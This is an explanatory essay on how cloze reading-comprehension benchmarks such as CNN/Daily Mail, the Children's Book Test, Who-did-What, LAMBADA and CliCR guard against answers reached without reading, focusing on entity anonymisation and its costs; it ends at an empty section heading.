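# How cloze reading benchmarks guard against answers that need no reading

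## What a cloze reading test asks, and three ways to answer without reading

In a cloze test, the reader fills in words that have been removed from a text. Teachers and psychologists have given these tests to people since the 1950s, and researchers in natural language processing have used them since the 2010s to measure how well computer programs read. The tests are easy to write and mark, because any sentence can be made into a question and the right answer is the word that was removed. But a person or program can often find the missing word without reading the text, and much of the work in building a cloze test goes into preventing that.

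### From Taylor's blanks to tests for machines

The American researcher Wilson Taylor introduced and named the cloze procedure in 1953. *The Cloze Procedure as a Testing and Teaching Device* (Gibbs, 1976) traces the name to "closure", the Gestalt psychology term for people's tendency to see a broken circle as a whole one. Taylor wanted to measure readability, meaning how hard a text is for its readers. The formulas of the time counted features such as sentence length and short words. Taylor instead deleted words, asked people to fill the gaps, and counted how many of the original words they recovered. *Seventy Years of Cloze Testing* (Špetla and Foltýnek, 2026) describes the form that became standard. The tester takes a passage of around 300 words, often leaves the first and last sentences whole, and deletes every fifth, seventh or twelfth word. Only the original word earns a point, though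 small spelling mistakes are accepted.

Taylor deleted words by rule so that a large enough set of blanks would include each kind of word in roughly the proportion found in the text. In an ordinary sentence-completion test, an examiner instead picks words to check whether pupils know particular facts. But deleting by rule also produces blanks that are very easy to fill. Gibbs repeats one of Taylor's examples, "Please pass the ___", which people complete with "salt" more often than with "sodium chloride" or "blowtorch".

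In 1971 the psychologist John Carroll turned this into an objection to cloze as a test of comprehension. Carroll argued that scores depended on the words close to the blank, and that people could do well even on meaningless text if the grammar gave them cues. Špetla and Foltýnek count at least 16 studies that tested the objection, and all but three found that cloze scores do respond to links between sentences. Brown (2002), in *Do Cloze Tests Work?*, looked back on two decades of work with these tests and took neither side, because some blanks depend on their own sentence and others on the wider text. Brown had also given the same cloze test to several groups of students. Its reliability, a measure of how consistently a test ranks the people who take it, was 0.95 for one group and 0.31 for another, largely because ability varied much more in the first group. A blank that separates good readers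 from poor ones in one population may not do so in another, and there is no obvious reason why computer programs should be different.

An early cloze test for machines had no text to read beyond the sentence itself. Zweig and Burges (2011), in *The Microsoft Research Sentence Completion Challenge*, took 1,040 sentences from Sherlock Holmes books, removed one uncommon word from each, and offered five words to choose from. One sentence gives a minimum age for red-headed men, and the options are 800, seven, twenty-one, 1,200 and 60,000. Zweig and Burges (2012) point out in *A Challenge Set for Advancing Language Modeling* that this question requires knowing how old a man can be. They welcomed such items because they wanted programs to use meaning and not just word patterns. In a reading test, the same knowledge is a problem because it can let a program answer without reading the passage.

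A *cloze question* is a sentence that lacks one word or name, which the reader must restore. The sentence with the blank is the *target sentence*, though many papers call it the question or the query. The *passage* is a separate text from which the reader is meant to work out the answer. Hermann, Kočiský and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend*, write the task as estimating *p*(*a* | *c*, *q*), the probability of an answer *a* given a passage *c* and a question *q*. If *q* alone is enough to identify the right *a*, a correct answer is no evidence that anyone read the passage. A *shortcut* is a way of answering correctly without using the passage as the test-maker intended.

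### One question about a Bulgarian striker

An item from Who-did-What illustrates the shortcuts. Who-did-What is a benchmark (a fixed set of questions on which researchers compare programs) that Onishi, Wang and colleagues built from newswire articles (*Who did What*, 2016). The passage reports a UEFA Cup match in which Tottenham, a London football club, won 2–0 in Tel Aviv. The captain, Robbie Keane, scored first, and Dimitar Berbatov headed the second goal. Berbatov insists that he is happy at the club but admits that reports linking him with a move have affected his performances. In the target sentence, which comes from a different article, Tottenham's manager, Juande Ramos, hints that XXX may go if "the Bulgaria striker" says plainly that he is unhappy. The choices for XXX are Robbie Keane and Dimitar Berbatov.

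Readers are meant to answer the question from the passage. The target sentence concerns a player who might be unhappy and might leave, and the press has linked only one player in the passage, Berbatov, with a move. The portions of the article that Onishi and colleagues print do not mention Bulgaria.

A football fan needs none of this, because Berbatov played for Bulgaria and the blank in the target sentence is for a Bulgaria striker. Background knowledge can also eliminate wrong answers. Someone who has never heard of Berbatov but knows that Keane played for the Republic of Ireland can rule out Keane and choose whoever is left. A program can pick up either fact from its training text because, for example, "Berbatov" and "Bulgaria" often occur together there.

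Someone who knows nothing about either player can still answer correctly half the time by tossing a coin, because the reader chooses from a *candidate list* of possible answers, and here the list has only one wrong answer, or *distractor*. The accuracy expected from random picking is the *chance score*. For a whole test, it is the average over questions of one divided by the number of candidates, which can be higher than one divided by the average number of candidates. In a test with one two-choice question and one three-choice question, for example, the chance score is (1/2 + 1/3) / 2, or about 41.7%, whereas dividing one by the average of 2.5 choices gives 40%. Who-did-What has two to five choices per question and an average of 3.4 in its test set, which would suggest 29%. Onishi and colleagues compute a chance score of 32%, which is higher because many questions have only two choices.

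Cruder ways of using the list do better than chance on some tests. One can pick the person the passage mentions first, or most often, without understanding any of its sentences. Researchers run simple methods like these, called *baselines*, for comparison. The first-mention baseline would fail on the Berbatov question because Keane's name comes first.

Sometimes a reader can fill the blank from the words around it, without a candidate list or special knowledge. Almost everyone would complete the invented sentence "He locked the front door behind him and dropped the ___ into his pocket" with "key", without reading the rest of the passage.

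The standard baseline for this shortcut is an *n-gram language model*. A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to words in context, and the n-gram kind does so by counting short runs of words in a large body of text. A 5-gram model estimates the probability of a word from the four words before it:

*P*(word | four preceding words) ≈ (times the four words occur followed by that word) / (times the four words occur at all)

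Real systems adjust the counts to handle runs of words that never occur in the training text, but the principle is the same. After "Merry", such a model will strongly favour "Christmas". Hermann and colleagues give an example from the Daily Mail, a British newspaper, using headlines about a disease that a high-tech bra, saccharin or fish oil might help to beat. With the name of the disease blanked out, a model trained on that newspaper would answer "cancer" whatever the article contained, because the paper so often reports possible cures for it.

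In the invented sentence about the door, the four words before the blank are "him and dropped the". A 5-gram model uses only those four words to predict the blank, so it cannot use the earlier mention of the locked door. A person or a stronger program uses the whole sentence, so a blank that an n-gram model gets wrong can still be answerable without the passage.

### Four benchmarks, four sets of guards

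Hermann and colleagues, at Google DeepMind and Oxford, made the first large passage-based cloze benchmark from news stories on the CNN and Daily Mail websites. Hill, Bordes and colleagues at Facebook followed with the Children's Book Test (*The Goldilocks Principle*, 2015). Who-did-What and LAMBADA came out the next year. Paperno, Kruszewski and colleagues took LAMBADA's passages from unpublished novels (*The LAMBADA dataset*, 2016). All four benchmarks use deliberately chosen blanks instead of Taylor's rule of deleting every nth word.

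| Benchmark | Source text | What is removed | Candidates | Chance score | Main guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/Daily Mail (2015) | News articles with bullet-point summaries | One entity (such as a person, place or organisation) from a summary point | All entities in the article, about 25 on average | About 4% | Meaningless markers in place of names |
| Children's Book Test (2015) | Children's books from Project Gutenberg, a free online library | One name, noun, verb or preposition from the sentence that follows a 20-sentence extract | 10 | 10% | Distractors of the same word type as the answer |
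| Who-did-What (2016) | Newswire articles | One person from the first sentence of a second article on the same events | 2 to 5 | 32% | Separate articles for question and passage; deletion of questions that simple baselines solve |
| LAMBADA (2016) | Unpublished novels | The last word of a passage of about five or six sentences | No list | Near 0% | Human check that the target sentence alone is not enough |

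Hermann and colleagues give no chance score, so the 4% is one divided by 25. The true figure must be somewhat higher because, as in Who-did-What, articles with few names raise the average. LAMBADA has no candidate list, so its chance score depends on what one guesses from. A random pick from the 60,000-word vocabulary that Paperno and colleagues allowed their programs is almost never right. The passage narrows the choices, so a random word from it is right 1.6% of the time, and a random capitalised word 7.3%, since many of the missing words are characters' names.

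The guards differ partly because their designers disagreed about what to guard against. Hermann and colleagues wanted to exclude all world knowledge, so they replaced every name with a label such as *ent381*. Hill and colleagues left names visible because they hoped to reward programs that combine background knowledge with the text. Onishi and colleagues also kept real names and accepted programs that used outside resources. On that view, a program may use Berbatov's nationality to find the answer. But doing so does not show that it can read the match report, which matters to anyone using the score to measure reading.

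Cloze tasks also differ in what they require of the reader. In CNN/Daily Mail, the target sentence condenses the article, so the reader has to match a paraphrase to its source. In the Children's Book Test and LAMBADA, the target sentence continues the story, so the reader has to judge what would plausibly come next. Onishi and colleagues argue that the Children's Book Test measures story completion rather than reading comprehension, because stories contain surprises and the next event is often open. LAMBADA partly addresses this objection by keeping only passages whose last word two people in a row guessed exactly.

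### When a high score is evidence of reading

Suppose a program scores 70% on a cloze test. How much reading that implies depends on what the shortcuts could have earned, and a little arithmetic with invented numbers shows how strongly. Let *s* be the share of questions that some shortcut answers, *c* the chance score, and *r* the share of the remaining questions that the program answers by reading. If it guesses whenever it cannot read the answer off the passage, its accuracy is

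*s* + (1 − *s*) × (*r* + (1 − *r*) × *c*)

A score of 70% can reflect different amounts of reading, depending on the number of candidate answers and the share of questions that shortcuts can answer. If each question has two candidates and shortcuts answer 40% of the questions, a program that never reads and guesses the rest scores 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5, or 70%. With ten candidates and the same shortcuts, that program scores 46%, and a score of 70% means that a program answered about 44% of the remaining questions by reading. With ten candidates and no shortcuts, a score of 70% means that it answered two thirds of all the questions by reading.

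When shortcuts score high on a test, a program's own high score doesn't show whether it read the passages or used the shortcuts. Low shortcut scores are more reassuring, but only about the shortcuts that were tried with a method strong enough to exploit them. If a 5-gram model fails on the sentence about the front door, for example, a more capable program might still answer it without the story. The fair comparison is to give the program being tested the same questions without their passages and measure its score.

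## Replacing names with markers

A program trained on the Daily Mail can fill in the X in "beat breast X" with "cancer" without reading the article. To prevent this, Hermann and colleagues used *anonymisation*, replacing every name in the passage and the question with an *entity marker*, a meaningless label such as ent381.

### One story, step by step

Hermann and colleagues illustrate the method with a story about Jeremy Clarkson, who presented the BBC programme "Top Gear". The article first reports that a BBC producer whom Clarkson allegedly struck will not press charges. It later reports that the BBC dropped Clarkson after an investigation found that he had attacked "producer Oisin Tymon". The question is "Producer X will not press charges against Jeremy Clarkson, his lawyer says", and the answer is Oisin Tymon. Anyone who had followed the news that month could have answered without reading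 the article.

The procedure has three steps:

1. A coreference system groups the expressions that refer to the same thing. (*Coreference* is the relation between such expressions.) "Jeremy Clarkson" and "Clarkson" go into one group.
2. Each group gets one marker, which replaces its names in both the article and the question. Clarkson becomes ent212, the BBC ent381, "Top Gear" ent153 and Tymon ent193. Even "British" becomes ent180. In the printed example, "he", "his" and "host" stay as ordinary words.
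3. The program that loads the data shuffles the markers every time it loads the item, in training and in testing. On the next pass Clarkson might be ent47, and ent212 might be the BBC.

The question now asks which producer will not press charges against ent212, so a reader can no longer choose a label by remembering the Clarkson affair. The reader has to work out from the opening sentence that this is the producer ent212 allegedly struck, then find the later sentence in which "he" attacks producer ent193.

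A neural network stores a vector, a list of numbers, for every word and marker in its vocabulary, and training adjusts those numbers. The shuffle changes which vector stands for which entity. Kadlec, Schmid and colleagues (2016), in *Text Understanding with the Attention Sum Reader Network*, trained on batches of 32 questions and randomly reassigned the entities to vectors for each batch. They also avoided vectors already trained on other text.

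DeepMind's *rc-data*, the code other researchers use to rebuild the two datasets, writes a file for each question that contains the article's web address and ends with a list matching markers to names. The protection therefore depends on the experimenter withholding both from the program being tested and shuffling the markers.

### What a program could learn about ent381

If ent381 meant the BBC in every article, it would appear near "broadcaster", "presenter" and "television" across thousands of stories, and training would adjust its vector to fit. The program would learn much of what it could have learned about "BBC", and it could fill a blank before "broadcaster" without reading the article. News text makes this easy because the same celebrities keep appearing, which *Attention-over-Attention Neural Networks for Reading Comprehension* (2016) gives as the reason for shuffling the markers.

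Shuffling the markers keeps each one from always standing for the same entity. Wang, Onishi and colleagues (2016), in *Emergent Predication Structure in Hidden State Vectors of Neural Readers*, put the number of markers in the CNN data at roughly 550. An article has about 26 entities, so if the shuffle spreads the markers evenly, each marker appears in about 18,000 of the 380,000 CNN training questions and stands for a different entity almost every time.

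Wang and colleagues also measured how strongly each marker's vector in a trained network matched the network's internal state at each word of the article. On CNN's validation questions (a set held out for tuning), the match averaged 10.7 where that marker appeared, 2.3 one word to either side, and −0.6 where it did not appear. A shuffled label can convey little more than where it appears, and the network had learned to use each marker as a pointer to those places in the text.

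### Other ways of numbering

Numbering entities by first appearance also keeps markers free of outside meaning, as random labels do. Chen, Bolton and Manning (2016) used this method in *A Thorough Examination of the CNN/Daily Mail Reading Comprehension Task*, so the first entity in a text is always entity1, the second entity2, and so on. With this numbering, their network trained faster, and its test accuracy rose from 72.7% to 73.6% on CNN and from 76.0% to 76.6% on the Daily Mail.

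Chen and colleagues describe the original numbers as arbitrary but do not test why the new ones help. There are at least two plausible reasons. First, an article with 26 entities now uses only the labels 1 to 26, so training adjusts a small set of vectors far more often. Second, the labels now indicate order of appearance, since entity1 is always the first entity mentioned, and news stories tend to introduce their main figures early. The program could get the same hint by reading the article from the top, and the hint adds no outside knowledge about the BBC or Clarkson.

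The gains are small enough to doubt. Kadlec and colleagues found that differences in random starting values alone gave their own network's test scores a standard deviation of 0.6 to 2.5 points. Chen and colleagues averaged five runs, which reduces this variation. The Daily Mail gain is smaller than the CNN gain but probably more reliable, because the Daily Mail test set has 53,182 questions and CNN's has 3,198.

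At the other extreme, a label can stand for the same entity across the whole dataset. *BIOMRC* (Stavropoulos, Pappas and colleagues, 2020) is a biomedical cloze test in which the passage is the abstract of a research article and the question is its title with one entity, such as a disease, removed. The candidate answers are the entities in the abstract, between six and seven on average. Every question comes in two settings. In Setting A, an entity has the same label throughout the dataset, so a program can learn, for instance, that a certain label stands for a drug. In Setting B, the numbering restarts from @entity0 in each item.

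They trained four neural readers on 87,500 questions and tested them on 6,250. Two were the AS Reader, by Kadlec and colleagues, and the AOA Reader, from *Attention-over-Attention Neural Networks for Reading Comprehension*. The other two use SciBERT, a language model pretrained on over a million scientific articles.

| Reader | Same label across the dataset (A) | Labels restart in each item (B) |
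|---|---|---|
| AS Reader | 62.4% | 66.2% |
| AOA Reader | 69.9% | 71.6% |
| SciBERT, adding up a candidate's mentions | 71.3% | 68.2% |
| SciBERT, taking a candidate's best mention | 80.0% | 79.1% |

If the programs had exploited the fixed labels, they should have scored higher in Setting A. Two scored higher and two scored lower, and Stavropoulos and colleagues found no strong evidence that any of them had learned lasting facts about the entities.

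I would not take this as evidence that fixed labels are safe.

The experiment gave the programs little chance to learn what the labels meant. Setting A has nearly 32,000 labels, and the 87,500 training questions have fewer than seven candidates each. A label therefore appears about 18 times on average, and many labels must be much rarer. Stavropoulos and colleagues lacked the computing power to use the full dataset, which has 700,000 training questions. The two SciBERT readers could hardly have learned the labels, because they kept SciBERT's parameters frozen and had no trainable vectors for the labels.

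An earlier test with more training data suggests the opposite. In *BioRead*, Pappas, Androutsopoulos and Papageorgiou trained the AOA Reader on 800,000 questions from biomedical articles. It scored 51.2% with dataset-wide labels and 49.9% with labels that restarted in each item. The difference is only 1.3 points, but it was measured on 50,000 test questions and favors dataset-wide labels, as one would expect if the program had learned something about them. Restarting or shuffling the labels takes almost no effort, so a builder who wants to exclude outside knowledge has no reason to accept that risk.

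Stavropoulos and colleagues also tested people on 30 questions in each setting. Biomedical experts scored 85% in Setting A and 62% in Setting B. The drop doesn't measure the effect of the numbering, because people in Setting A saw the real names next to the labels.

### What the markers leave in view

Markers hide an entity's identity, but not how often it occurs, where it first occurs, or whether the question already mentions it. In the same paper that introduced the markers, Hermann and colleagues measured how well some of these clues predict the answer.

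| Method | CNN test | Daily Mail test |
|---|---|---|
| Random pick | about 4% | about 4% |
| Most frequent entity in the article | 33.2% | 25.5% |
| Most frequent entity that is not in the question | 39.3% | 32.8% |
| Word-distance matching | 50.9% | 55.5% |
| Best neural network in the 2015 paper | 63.8% | 69.0% |

Counting how often each entity appears works because the questions are made from bullet points that summarise the article. A summary usually names the people and places the story is about, and the article mentions those repeatedly. In CNN's validation questions, the answer is among the three most frequent entities 58% of the time and among the top ten 85% of the time, so counting alone can usually narrow a list of 26 candidates to ten.

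Ruling out entities that the question already names helps a program guess the answer, because a writer rarely names the same person twice in one short sentence. *Dynamic Entity Representation with Max-pooling Improves Machine Reading* (Kobayashi, Tian and colleagues, 2016) includes a CNN question in which the "X" star Robert Downey Jr. gives a child a bionic arm, and the answer is "Iron Man". Downey's marker occurs more often than Iron Man's in the article's opening lines, so a simple count would favour Downey, but a program can rule him out because his marker is in the question.

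Trained networks do not fully learn this rule on their own. Hill and colleagues raised the CNN score of a group of their networks from 68.4% to 69.4% by removing every entity that appeared in the question from the candidate list. Kobayashi and colleagues built a similar adjustment into their network.

Word-distance matching uses the wording as well. The program lays the question over the article so that the blank falls on one mention of a candidate. For each remaining word in the question, it finds the nearest copy of that word in the article and counts how many places it is from where the question would put it. The total penalty for that mention is

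Σ min(*d*ᵢ, *m*)

where *d*ᵢ is the distance for the question's *i*th word and *m* is a cap, which Hermann and colleagues set at 8. A word with no copy nearby costs the full 8. The candidate with the lowest total wins.

Hermann and colleagues give "Tom Hanks is friends with X's manager, Scooter Brown" as an example of a question that suits this method. The article has "good friends with Scooter Brown, manager for Carly Rae Jepson", so most of the question's words appear near the right answer, Jepson. But Scooter Brown fits the formula even better, because "friends with" comes directly before his name. Matching finds Jepson only if the program also skips names that are already in the question.

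The method works on news because the bullet points often reuse the article's words, particularly in the Daily Mail, where it does best. It is much weaker when the target sentence continues a story. Hill and colleagues scored 39.8% with it on the name questions of the Children's Book Test, where random guessing scores 10%.

All three methods fail on the Clarkson question, at least on the lines that Hermann and colleagues print. Clarkson and the BBC each appear twice and Tymon, the correct answer, appears once, so counting picks Clarkson or the BBC, and leaving out Clarkson gives the BBC. Word-distance matching picks Clarkson, because the article has "struck by ent212 will not press charges against", and the last five of those words also follow the blank in the question. An even cruder clue gives the right answer, because the word before the blank is "producer", and Tymon's marker, ent193,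 is the only one in those lines that comes directly after "producer".

Chen and colleagues gave clues of this kind to a conventional classifier, which learns how much weight to put on each of a fixed set of features. The features included an entity's frequency, its first position, its word distance, whether it occurs in the question, and whether the one or two words beside it match those beside the blank. Other features covered shared sentences and grammatical links. The classifier scored 67.9% on CNN, higher than every network in the 2015 paper, and 68.3% on the Daily Mail.

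They then removed one feature at a time and retested on CNN's validation questions, where the full classifier scored 67.1%. Without the neighbouring-word match it scored 60.5%, without frequency 63.7%, and without first position 65.9%. Removing the check for entities in the question lowered the score by only 0.1 points. This is consistent with the six-point gain in the table, because a removal test measures only what a feature adds to the others, and the others can make up for much of what this one contributes.

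Some of the networks were probably using the same clues. Hermann and colleagues forced a version of their network to give every word of the article equal weight, and it scored 39.4% on CNN, almost exactly the score from always choosing the article's most frequent entity that is not in the question. The AS Reader adds up its scores for all of a candidate's mentions, which favours frequent candidates by design, and Kadlec and colleagues found that its accuracy fell sharply as the right answer became rarer in the article.

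The frequency clue is hard to remove afterwards. Stavropoulos and colleagues deleted every question whose answer was the single most frequent entity in the abstract. Always picking the most frequent entity then scored 10.5%, worse than chance. But the deletion creates another clue, because a program that knows about it can rule out the most frequent entity and pick the second most frequent. That method scored 44.3%, and picking the first entity mentioned scored 37.6%.

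Replacing names with markers guards against answers from memory but does very little against shortcuts that use the passage itself. Hermann and colleagues had argued that, after anonymisation, the only strategy left was to use the article, and that performance on their data therefore "truly measures reading comprehension capability". They were nearly right that a program has to use the article, since even counting markers and matching words require it. But a program can do both without working out what any sentence means, so its performance does not necessarily measure comprehension.

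The formula from the first section gives an estimate of how much this matters for a score. If one ignores shortcuts, the best 2015 network's 63.8% on CNN implies that it answered about 62% of the questions by reading. If word-distance matching accounts for 50.9% of the questions, the network got only about 26% of the rest right. Allowing for lucky guesses at the 4% chance score, it must have answered about 23% of the rest by reading, or 11% of all the questions. The 11% is a minimum, since the network may also have read some of the articles for which matching would have been enough. Based on the score alone, the share of questions it answered by reading could be anywhere from 11% to 62%.

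## What hiding names gains and what it costs

If a program answers some questions from memory, hiding the names should lower its score. Several groups have tested this by training and running the same program twice, once with real names and once with markers in their place. The score fell on some benchmarks but rose by nearly 19 points on one. Taking knowledge away can't raise a score, so the markers must also affect it in some other way.

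### The Children's Book Test with placeholders

Hill and colleagues left the words visible in the Children's Book Test, but in an appendix they ran their best network on a version with placeholders. These replaced every mention of the ten candidates in both the training and test questions. The network stores five-word windows from the passage, each centred on a mention of a candidate, and compares them with the five words around the blank. It scores each candidate by adding up the results for all its windows.

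| Word removed | Real words | Placeholders | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 66.6% | 58.1% | 8.5 |
| Common nouns | 63.0% | 47.3% | 15.7 |
| Verbs | 69.0% | 47.4% | 21.6 |
| Prepositions | 70.3% | 52.2% | 18.1 |

Placeholders take away both a shortcut and a legitimate ability, so the last column isn't the share of questions that the network answered by shortcut. Take the invented question "She ___ the kettle and put it on the stove", with "filled", "married" and "whispered" among the candidates. Anyone who sees the three verbs picks "filled". With placeholders, the reader has to work out from the rest of the story which label stands for something one does to a kettle, and a story that uses each verb once or twice may not give enough evidence. Knowing what "fill" means is part of the English needed to read any story, but here it also lets the reader fill the blank without the story.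 The 21.6 points don't separate the effect of losing the shortcut from the effect of losing the ability.

Placeholders block some very crude shortcuts. One is to always pick the candidate that is most common in the training books, which scores 37.3% on verbs and 31.5% on prepositions, where chance is 10%, but only 12.0% on names. Placeholders therefore remove a larger advantage from the verb and preposition questions than from the name questions.

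Accuracy falls least on names, probably because a name in a story mostly just identifies someone. Even that 8.5-point drop is hard to attribute to memories of the characters. Hill and colleagues trained on 98 books, tested on five others, and used no word vectors from a larger body of text, so the network can have known very little about the people in the test stories. It could have learned more general things, such as that "Esther" is a woman's name or that "fingers" is not a name. One printed question reads "She thought that Mr. ___ had exaggerated matters a little", and its candidates include Esther, fingers and spite because the passage has too few names to fill the list. The network can rule out all three if it sees the real words. If it sees only placeholders, it needs the clue that "Mr." comes directly before two of the placeholders in the passage.

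The network kept most of its ability to answer name questions when placeholders replaced the names. It still did far better on these questions than word-distance matching (39.8%) or picking the passage's most frequent candidate (33.5%), both of which used the same passage.

### Why markers can make a test easier

Wang and colleagues made the same comparison on Who-did-What, which normally shows real names. They used the Stanford Reader, the network Chen and colleagues built for CNN/Daily Mail. It scored 45.8% with real names and 64.5% after they replaced the names with markers and retrained it.

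The Stanford Reader learns a separate vector for every possible answer. With real names, the answer to a test question may never have been a choice in training, so its vector is close to useless. With markers, there are only a few answers to learn, and each appears very often in training. The markers also show the network which words in the passage are candidates and which mentions refer to the same person. Matching those mentions is a large part of reading a news story, and here software does it in advance.

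Wang and colleagues then gave the network this help without hiding the names. They attached five extra numbers to each word of the passage, one for each possible choice. If a word refers to a candidate, that candidate's number is one, and all the other numbers are zero. A network with these pointers scored 64.4%, practically the same as with markers. This suggests that the whole gain came from pointing out the candidates and shortening the list of answers. The network with pointers could also see the names but got no visible benefit from them, so it had probably learned little about these people from its 186,000 training questions, unlike a model that has read much of the web.

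How much hiding names helps depends on the software used to find them. Wang and colleagues found that accuracy was about two points higher with a name-recognition program than with simple string matching.

Inconsistent hiding of names complicates the comparison between Who-did-What and CNN. On CNN, all four networks that Onishi and colleagues compared were given markers in place of names. On Who-did-What, the Attentive Reader and the Stanford Reader still got markers, but the Attention Sum and Gated-Attention Readers got the real names. The first pair scored up to 10 points lower on Who-did-What than on CNN, and the second pair up to 17 points lower. Onishi and colleagues attribute the difference to removing questions that the most frequent name answers, since the second pair adds up a candidate's mentions. That is plausible, but some of the second pair's extra loss may come from losing the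 markers.

### Marked, hidden and plain: the CliCR experiment

Šuster and Daelemans (2018), in *CliCR*, tested marking and hiding separately. They built about 105,000 cloze questions from nearly 12,000 medical case reports. Each question is one of the learning points listed in a report, with a medical entity removed. In one question, doctors should reduce steroids gradually to avoid ___. The answer is "relapse", and the report describes a patient whose doctors did this "with no clinical relapse". The candidate answers are all the medical entities in the report, which is about 1,500 words long.

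The reports come in three versions. The plain version has no marks. The marked version turns each entity into a single unit, even if its name has several words, and keeps the name visible. The hidden version replaces each unit with a meaningless label. *Exact match* counts only answers that agree with a correct answer word for word, apart from details such as articles and punctuation. *F1* gives partial credit for shared words.

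| Who or what answers | Text | Exact match | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated-Attention Reader | Plain | 14.9% | 33.9% |
| Gated-Attention Reader | Marked | 22.2% | 30.2% |
| Gated-Attention Reader | Hidden | 24.5% | 33.2% |
| Stanford Reader | Marked | 6.1% | 11.4% |
| Stanford Reader | Hidden | 19.6% | 27.2% |
| Similarity of surrounding words, no network | Marked | 20.8% | 29.4% |
| Medical expert | – | 35% | 53.7% |
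| Person with little medical knowledge | – | 31% | 45.1% |

Marking alone raised the Gated-Attention Reader's exact match by 7.3 points but lowered its F1, mostly because the marks show where each entity begins and ends. In plain text the network adds up its weights for every word of a candidate, which favours long candidates. Its answers averaged 3.7 words, while the correct ones have about two and a half. When the correct answer was "chest CT", it gave "interval CT scans of the chest", which exact match counts as wrong, though a doctor might accept it. Marking therefore makes the task easier without improving the network's understanding of the report. Šuster and Daelemans note that it also makes the task less realistic, because software may fail to recognise the entities in a new text.

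Hiding the names as well raised exact match by a further 2.3 points for one network and 13.5 for the other. Medical names may still be useful to a reader, because the marked version made them hard for the networks to use. The networks used word vectors trained on billions of words of biomedical text, and those vectors cover single words. A fused unit such as "chest CT" has no vector of its own, so to the network it starts out almost as meaningless as a label. The reports also contain nearly 592,000 distinct entities, while the hidden version needs only several hundred labels, each of which appears often.

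*Constructing Datasets for Multi-hop Reading Comprehension Across Documents* (2017) includes MedHop, a test about drugs. Each drug in MedHop already has a one-word identifier, so masking simplifies less, and masking the candidates lowered performance. A fair measure of what names contribute would mark the candidates equally well in the masked and unmasked versions, and would give the program usable knowledge of the names in the unmasked one.

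### Language models that know the names already

Large language models already have that knowledge. In *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models*, Deußer, Hahnbück and colleagues (2026) tested five models from 2024 on eleven benchmarks, none of them a cloze test of the kind described here. They were studying privacy, but they made the same comparison. Software replaced each name with a category and a number, so that London might become LOC-1 throughout an item. It then restored the original names in the model's answer before the answer was marked.

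Two of the benchmarks supply long texts full of names. On RGB, where a model answers questions with the help of retrieved documents, all five models lost between 22 and 48 points, and GPT-4o mini fell from 80% to 32%. On MuSR, which asks about invented stories such as murder mysteries, no model's score moved by more than three points. This fits the Children's Book Test result. In an invented story, a suspect's name only has to distinguish that suspect from the others, and a distinct label does this just as well. When Deußer and colleagues replaced every name with the same blank mark, GPT-4o mini's score on MuSR dropped to 52%, compared with 70% for numbered labels.

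The RGB drop is harder to interpret. The models may have already known some of the answers, or hiding names may have made the documents much harder to follow, since an RGB item has about 35 different entities, compared with about nine in a MuSR item. Software mistakes and answers in the wrong format would also count against the model. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, four of the five models scored higher with the names hidden. Deußer and colleagues suspect that names prompt models to repeat false associations from their training text.

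Telling GPT-4o mini that the text was anonymised made no consistent difference.

### Questions that markers spoil

Average scores don't show which kinds of questions a system gets right. Chen and colleagues sorted 100 random questions from CNN's validation set, with the markers in place, by what a reader needs to answer them. They then checked which ones their feature-based classifier and their neural network got right.

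| What the question involves | Questions | Classifier correct | Neural network correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| The words next to the blank also appear next to the answer in the article | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| One sentence in the article has the same meaning in other words | 41 | 32 | 39 |
| Only a partial clue, such as a shared word or idea | 19 | 14 | 17 |
| Several sentences together | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| A coreference error affecting the answer or another key entity | 8 | 4 | 3 |
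| Ambiguous or too hard for a person | 17 | 2 | 1 |
| All | 100 | 66 | 74 |

In a typical paraphrase question, the reader must identify X, who understands why a certain player won't be at his tournament. The article quotes the organiser, who says the player called personally to explain his absence. The neural network outperforms the classifier almost entirely on questions like this one and on those with partial clues. The classifier depends much more on identical wording. Removing its check for matching words beside the blank lowered its score on the full validation set by more than six points, whereas removing word distance, shared sentences or grammatical links lowered it by between 1.1 and 1.7 points each.

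Chen and colleagues regard the last two groups, a quarter of the sample, as effectively unanswerable, so they expected that no program would score much above 75%. Averaging the predictions of five of their networks gave 77.6% on the CNN test set. The classifier got six of the 25 questions in those two groups right, where random picking would get about one, so the articles still contained some clues, even if only how often a name appeared. All but two of the other 75 questions depend on a single sentence. Hiding the names therefore left a test that mostly measures whether a program can find the right sentence and match it to the question.

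It is unclear how many of the 25 are due to the markers. In one of the hard questions, pilot error and snow were the reasons given for the "X plane crash". The article describes a small aircraft carrying ent5, ent6 and ent7 that crashed a few miles from ent9, near ent10. Any of the passengers or a place could fill the blank. The details fit the 1959 crash near Clear Lake, Iowa, that killed the musicians Buddy Holly, Ritchie Valens and J. P. "The Big Bopper" Richardson. If that is the crash, a reader who could see the names would probably write "Buddy Holly", because people usually call it the Buddy Holly crash. But that is knowledge from outside the article, which Hermann and colleagues wanted to exclude. The markers made the question unanswerable, but the article may never have contained the answer, even with the names visible.

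The coreference errors are a clearer loss. In one question, a disgusted rapper cancels a show for ent280, while in the article a hip-hop star cancels a show for ent249. Both labels stand for the SAEs, a college fraternity, but the software failed to connect them. A reader who saw the names would have had a better chance of noticing the link. Chen and colleagues did not restore the names and retry the 25 questions, which would have shown how many the markers had spoiled.

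Deußer and colleagues give a similar example, a school science question about solar eclipses in which the software replaced "Earth" and "Sun" but left "Moon". The model answered correctly before the change and wrongly after it, and they take this as evidence that hiding names can make the right answer impossible to identify. The example is weaker than it looks, because the Moon blocks something in only one of the four options, so a careful reader who knows what a solar eclipse is could still find the answer.

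Hiding names probably lowers people's scores less than it appears to in the biomedical test by Stavropoulos and colleagues. Computer science students fell from 82% with names to 56% without them, and the experts' scores dropped by a similar amount. But each setting used a different set of 30 questions, and the set without names was probably harder to begin with. The four neural readers also scored 19 points lower on that set on average, although they did about equally well in both settings on 6,250 questions.

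Markers can also hide too little. A CNN story in the paper by Chen and colleagues opens with "if you feel a ripple in the force today" and announces the first gay character in the official ent6. Most readers will recognize ent6 as *Star Wars*. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) describes the same weakness in an attempt to train a language model on text without names. The software used to remove names missed 10–13% of the mentions, and a description such as "the 44th President" can identify someone as surely as a name. Pronouns still show whether a person is a man or a woman. A well-informed program can therefore sometimes recover the names in a CNN question and answer from memory.

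### Whether to hide names at all

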